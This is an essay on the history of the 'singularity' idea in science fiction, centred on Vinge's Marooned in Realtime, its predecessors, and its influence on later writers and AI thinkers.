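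The Overlords are far more intelligent than any human, but they can't make this change themselves. They serve the Overmind without understanding it, and they study humanity in the hope of learning what they lack. Clarke had therefore already written about a limit that some minds can't pass. In one respect it is stricter than Vinge's, because the Overlords can't pass it despite their intelligence, while people in the speech about the twenty-third century pass theirs by becoming more intelligent.

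*Vinge's Road to the Singularity* treats Clarke's ending as roughly what happened to Vinge's humanity, and points out that Clarke put the change at the end of his story while Vinge put it before his begins. This affects what the characters can know. Rodricks sees the children go, though he can't follow them, while Wil Brierson doesn't know whether anybody went.

In Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, the change begins in a biotechnology laboratory. Bear published it as a story in *Analog* in June 1983 and as a novel in 1985. A researcher named Vergil Ulam makes some of his own white blood cells intelligent, and when his employer orders him to destroy them, he injects them into himself. The cells multiply, rebuild him, escape and absorb most of the people in North America. Another infected scientist talks with the cells in his body, which lets Bear show more of the transformation from the inside than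 Clarke does. A few people are immune, including a slow-witted young woman in New York who wanders through the transformed city trying to make sense of it. Vinge cited the book in his 1993 essay, according to SF Encyclopedia.

Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954) is closer to Vinge's abandoned planet than either. The Earth drifts out of a region of space that has been slowing nerve cells, and every person and animal becomes much more intelligent. People lose interest in their jobs, civilization collapses, and the new geniuses eventually decide to leave for the stars. The people who inherit the Earth had mental disabilities before the change and are now about as intelligent as an ordinary person was. A former farmhand leads one group of them, with some very clever animals for company. The change is a natural accident that happens only once. No invention causes it, although the new geniuses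 invent a great deal afterward.

Vinge named Anderson, Olaf Stapledon and John W. Campbell among his sources in *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview with Reason. He didn't say which of their books he meant. Campbell is an odd source, since he was the editor who told Vinge that nobody could write a superhuman's story. Vinge recalled that many of these writers had thought about the consequences of superintelligence, but often not about the possibility that it might come soon.

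The fear of machines that outgrow people is older still. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a country has given up advanced machinery to prevent this. Stephens notes that Butler expected machines to improve through a kind of natural selection, so he anticipated their rivalry with people but not a runaway process of redesign. Outside fiction, the historian Henry Adams proposed a formula for accelerating progress based on how much coal a society burns. According to Stephens, Adams forecast that the decisive change would come in 2025.

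| Work | Cause of the change | Whether the reader sees it | Who is left behind | Called a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Childhood's End* (1953) | Mental evolution under alien supervision | Yes, from outside | The adults, who die out, and the Overlords | No |
| *Brain Wave* (1954) | The Earth leaves a region that slowed nerve cells | Yes, from inside and outside | People with mental disabilities, and animals | No |
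| *Blood Music* (1985) | Intelligent cells from a laboratory | Yes, partly from inside | A few immune people | No |
| *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) | Disputed; greater intelligence is one theory | No | About three hundred people in stasis | Yes, by some characters |

### How much of the claim holds

Walton's version is wrong, since Vinge had already used the word "singularity" on a panel in 1982 and in *Omni* in January 1983. She may have meant only that this book brought the idea into novels, which is much easier to defend.

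Stephens's phrase "explicitly devoted" is also weak because the survivors never confirm that a singularity took place, and Vinge gives more pages to the murder and the colony's quarrels than to the disappearance. The phrase would fit Vinge's 1993 essay better, but that essay is nonfiction.

Vinge's best claim is to have used the name in a novel first. The SF Dictionary has no quotation between the *Omni* column and a story in the April 1989 issue of *Analog*, but *Analog*'s readers had already met the word in the 1986 serial of *Marooned in Realtime*. The gap also shows that such lists are weak evidence of who used a word first. Volunteers send in the quotations they happen to find, and if they missed a Hugo finalist, they could easily have missed an obscure short story from 1984.

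The narrowest claim is that *Marooned in Realtime* is the earliest known novel to use the word "singularity" for a technological rise in intelligence after which ordinary people can no longer predict or understand events. If the word isn't required, *Blood Music* described such a change a year earlier. If the cause doesn't have to be technological either, Clarke and Anderson described one three decades before Vinge.

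Any book can be first at something if the description is specific enough. This description is still of some interest because the name gave people something to debate, which the earlier idea of the Overmind had not done.

### Brand's magazine and More's reading list

Resemblances between texts can be misleading evidence of influence. The closest match to the novel's speech about intelligence is I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion. A critic comparing the two would probably have named Good as Vinge's source, but Vinge told *Reason* that he didn't find the paper until probably the 1990s. The hero of Greg Bear's *Blood Music* shares a surname with Stan Ulam, the mathematician who recorded John von Neumann's remark about a singularity. The shared name could be a private joke or a coincidence, but it isn't evidence that Bear got the idea from either mathematician.

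Stewart Brand's own statement is better evidence of the novel's influence. In his introduction to Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), the magazine version of the essay, he wrote that the idea "has haunted me since I first read of it" in *Marooned in Realtime*. Brand had invited Vinge to write about his current views for an issue of *Whole Earth Review* he was guest-editing. Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject at the NASA-sponsored symposium, and he later revised it and sent it in.

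The contents list of Whole Earth Review (1993), in the magazine's own archive, shows the essay on page 88 of the winter issue, *Across Realtime* among the items on page 95, and a companion article by William Calvin, "Cautions on the Superhuman Transition", on page 96. The issue also includes articles on child abuse, French farming and home schooling, so many of its readers would not have gone looking for a paper from an aerospace symposium.

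Vinge had presented the essay in March 1993, before he answered Brand's invitation, so the novel didn't cause it. But the novel did lead Brand to ask for something on the subject, which helped bring the essay to a wider public. How much it helped is hard to judge, since copies also circulated online.

Brand returned to the novel in 1999, when he retold its mystery in *The Clock of the Long Now*, a book about a project to build a clock that would run for ten thousand years. He thought the mere prospect of a singularity was already changing behavior. People had begun to speak of the near future in months instead of years, and to praise haste they might once have called reckless. He assumed humanity would somehow avoid the singularity and believed early warnings would help. He also reports that the clock's designer, Danny Hillis, had adopted Vinge's term, but he doesn't credit the novel, set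 fifty million years ahead, with inspiring the clock.

Max More, a founder of the extropian movement, kept track of when he read things. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he recalls reading the novel in May 1989 and being fascinated by its "long-term perspective". He is describing its treatment of deep time and doesn't credit it with introducing him to the singularity. He had read *True Names* in 1987. The date suggests that he read it in the collection published that year, in which case he had probably already seen Vinge's definition of the singularity. The Vinge text he later helped to reprint, in *The Transhumanist Reader*, was the 1993 essay, not the novel.

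### Which Vinge the writers on AI had read

Eliezer Yudkowsky also names *True Names*. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a message to a mailing list, describes how he took the book out of a library and came to a sentence on page 47. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

The sentence Yudkowsky quotes combines words from the *Omni* column with a phrase from *Marooned in Realtime* about extrapolation breaking down. The sentence changed the course of his life, but he found it in a different book.

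A few months later he published an essay called "Staring Into the Singularity", much of which he later considered wrong. In the 1998 message, he was still sure that superhuman minds, which he called Powers, would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms". He still wanted to go ahead, and asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute, which became one of the first organizations to work on the dangers of superintelligent AI. He is now one of the best-known advocates of stopping its development.

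Vinge, too, uses "Power" for a godlike intelligence in his 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which one such mind destroys or absorbs millions of civilizations. The shared term suggests that a second Vinge novel influenced Yudkowsky's thinking, again one other than *Marooned in Realtime*.

Other people who write about AI make similar choices. Hanson began his critical discussion with the 1993 essay, which he calls Vinge's first article on the topic, overlooking the 1983 one in *Omni*. Noahpinion credits the two essays with basically all the concepts that AI engineers, effective altruists and their opponents still argue about. The blog adds that it was his fiction that really made Vinge the father of the Singularity, and singles out *True Names*, with its relentlessly self-improving machines.

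The preference is easy to understand, because *True Names* has a threatening AI for readers who worry about AI. In *Marooned in Realtime*, the robots are obedient, the murderer is an archaeologist, and the singularity may never have happened. If it did, the minds involved were probably human.

Vinge's idea reached one AI researcher through another author's story. The 1989 quotation in the SF Dictionary comes from Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction", in which a character explains the Singularity and credits Vinge, whose name is slightly garbled as "Vernor and Vinge". Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, named Stiegler's story as an inspiration for one he published in January 2025. It is unclear from the quotation which of Vinge's works Stiegler had read, but he wrote regularly for *Analog*, which serialized *Marooned in Realtime*, so he could have read the novel there.

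### Going through the change

The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) counts *Marooned in Realtime* among the attempts to write about the far side of the Singularity, even though nobody can tell what it will be like. That description doesn't quite fit, because Vinge's characters reach a time after the Singularity but find only an empty planet. Other writers have tried to take the reader through the Singularity itself.

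Stiegler's collection *The Gentle Seduction* (1990) dates its title story to 1989, the same year as his essay "Hypermedia and the Singularity". Leveau-Vallier's short account of the story, also titled *The Gentle Seduction* (2016), describes a heroine who meets headbands, nanobots, rejuvenation and immortality one at a time. Each worries her until she tries it, and then it no longer seems to matter. The reader has to accept only one novelty at a time, and by the end is following somebody far from human.

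Stiegler's hardest task comes late in the story, when he has to convey what it is like to be her. *The constant undertone of the singing formed the theme that bound her* (2010), a discussion on MetaFilter, has as its title a line in which singing holds a woman's mind together however many things she does at once. The image is good, but it gives an ordinary reader something familiar to imagine in place of something unfamiliar. It doesn't refute Campbell, who would have wanted to know what she was thinking.

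The headbands are a closer link to *Marooned in Realtime*, whose high-techs wear them too. Stiegler credits Vinge by name, so he may well have borrowed them. He could also have thought of them himself, because a headband is an obvious place for a device that reads the brain.

*The Gentle Romance*, by Ngo, follows a similar sequence in more detail. A lonely programmer switches on the AI assistant in his glasses. He then gets a program that predicts what he would think after longer reflection, then a brain scanner, then an implant that lets him keep the memories of his copies. He and his wife Elena give up their bodies, merge into one mind, raise three children who have never had bodies, and join a hive mind. When the hive has to decide whether to settle other stars, it splits up so that each member can choose separately. The programmer, alone in his head for the first time in decades, looks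 back on his younger self with love.

Vinge had wondered how much fellow-feeling a greatly enlarged mind could have for the person it grew from. In Ngo's story it has plenty, and Ngo makes this believable by having the man want to belong somewhere throughout. This was the author's choice, and he could have written an equally consistent story in which the later mind found the young man dull.

Ngo is also more realistic than *Marooned in Realtime* about refusers. Billions of people in his story stay in their bodies or remain separate individuals, and more of them join hive minds over time, with no particular date on which everyone is gone.

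In a 1997 interview with Natasha Vita-More, which More reprints in part, Vinge said he had tried in his stories to imagine emotions that superhumans have and humans don't. He also thought early posthumans might enjoy art enormously, because Homer and Shakespeare would not have already done anything that required more than human ability. Stiegler and Ngo rely on worry, loneliness and love instead. Readers already know these emotions, which helps them follow the characters but makes the change look smaller than it may be.

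### Staying outside it

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) takes the reader through the whole change without entering the greatest minds in it. It follows one family over several generations while machines take the solar system apart to build computers out of it. SF Encyclopedia points out that the characters witness these events from outside. They copy themselves, live in software and come back from the dead, but they remain recognizably human.

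Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) has a disappearance very like Vinge's. An artificial intelligence called the Eschaton emerges and removes most of humanity from the Earth overnight. But Stross explains what happened. The missing people turn up on other planets, and the Eschaton leaves a message identifying itself and forbidding anyone to interfere with its past through time travel. The Dasguptas find no such message in Vinge's novel, which leaves room for Juan Chanson's lectures about the disappearance. Stross still keeps the horizon Vinge described, because the Eschaton remains far beyond its human subjects.

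Paul Melko's *Singularity's Ring* (2008) comes closer to Vinge's question. A huge artificial ring circles the Earth, empty since the Singularity, and its former inhabitants have either transcended or died. The hero is a group of five teenagers who think together as one person. They are slightly more than human, but they have friends, rivals and lessons, so readers can care about them without imagining a godlike mind. Vinge achieves the same by making Wil an old-fashioned policeman.

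SF Encyclopedia also describes writers who avoid the problem by ending their stories early. David Marusek's *Counting Heads* (2005), for example, shows the strain on people as a singularity approaches, but ends before it arrives. Marta Korolev also sees the approach but not the arrival, as arguably does anyone reading in 2026.

None of these resemblances shows that Stross, Melko or Marusek took anything from *Marooned in Realtime*. By the time they were writing, the idea of the Singularity was widespread in science fiction. The SF Dictionary quotes a 1994 issue of *Science Fiction Eye* that already mocks excited talk about the Singularity as if it were an illness. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* reports that in 2011 the critic Neil Easterbrook listed the singularity, steampunk and slipstream as the three obsessions of current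 science fiction. A writer in 2005 could have picked up the idea from the 1993 essay, Ray Kurzweil, Stiegler or another writer at a convention.

### Prizes and reputation

*Marooned in Realtime* won the Prometheus Award, a libertarian prize, in 1987. It was also a finalist that year for the Hugo Award for best novel, which went to Orson Scott Card's *Speaker for the Dead*. Vinge later won that Hugo for three other novels, in 1993, 2000 and 2007.

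It did not become his best-known novel either. In his tribute after Vinge's death in March 2024, More guessed that *A Fire Upon the Deep* is the most famous of the novels apart from *True Names*. The SF Encyclopedia article on Vinge, revised in January 2026, praises the intricate plot of *Marooned in Realtime* but credits the influential concept to the 1993 paper. This is a fair judgment of influence, because the paper sets out an argument that critics can quote and attack, whereas in the novel one character makes the same argument and the others are free to disagree.

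The article on Vinge presents it as fact that an evolving humanity left the Earth behind, but the encyclopedia's entry on the singularity says only that the novel implies this.
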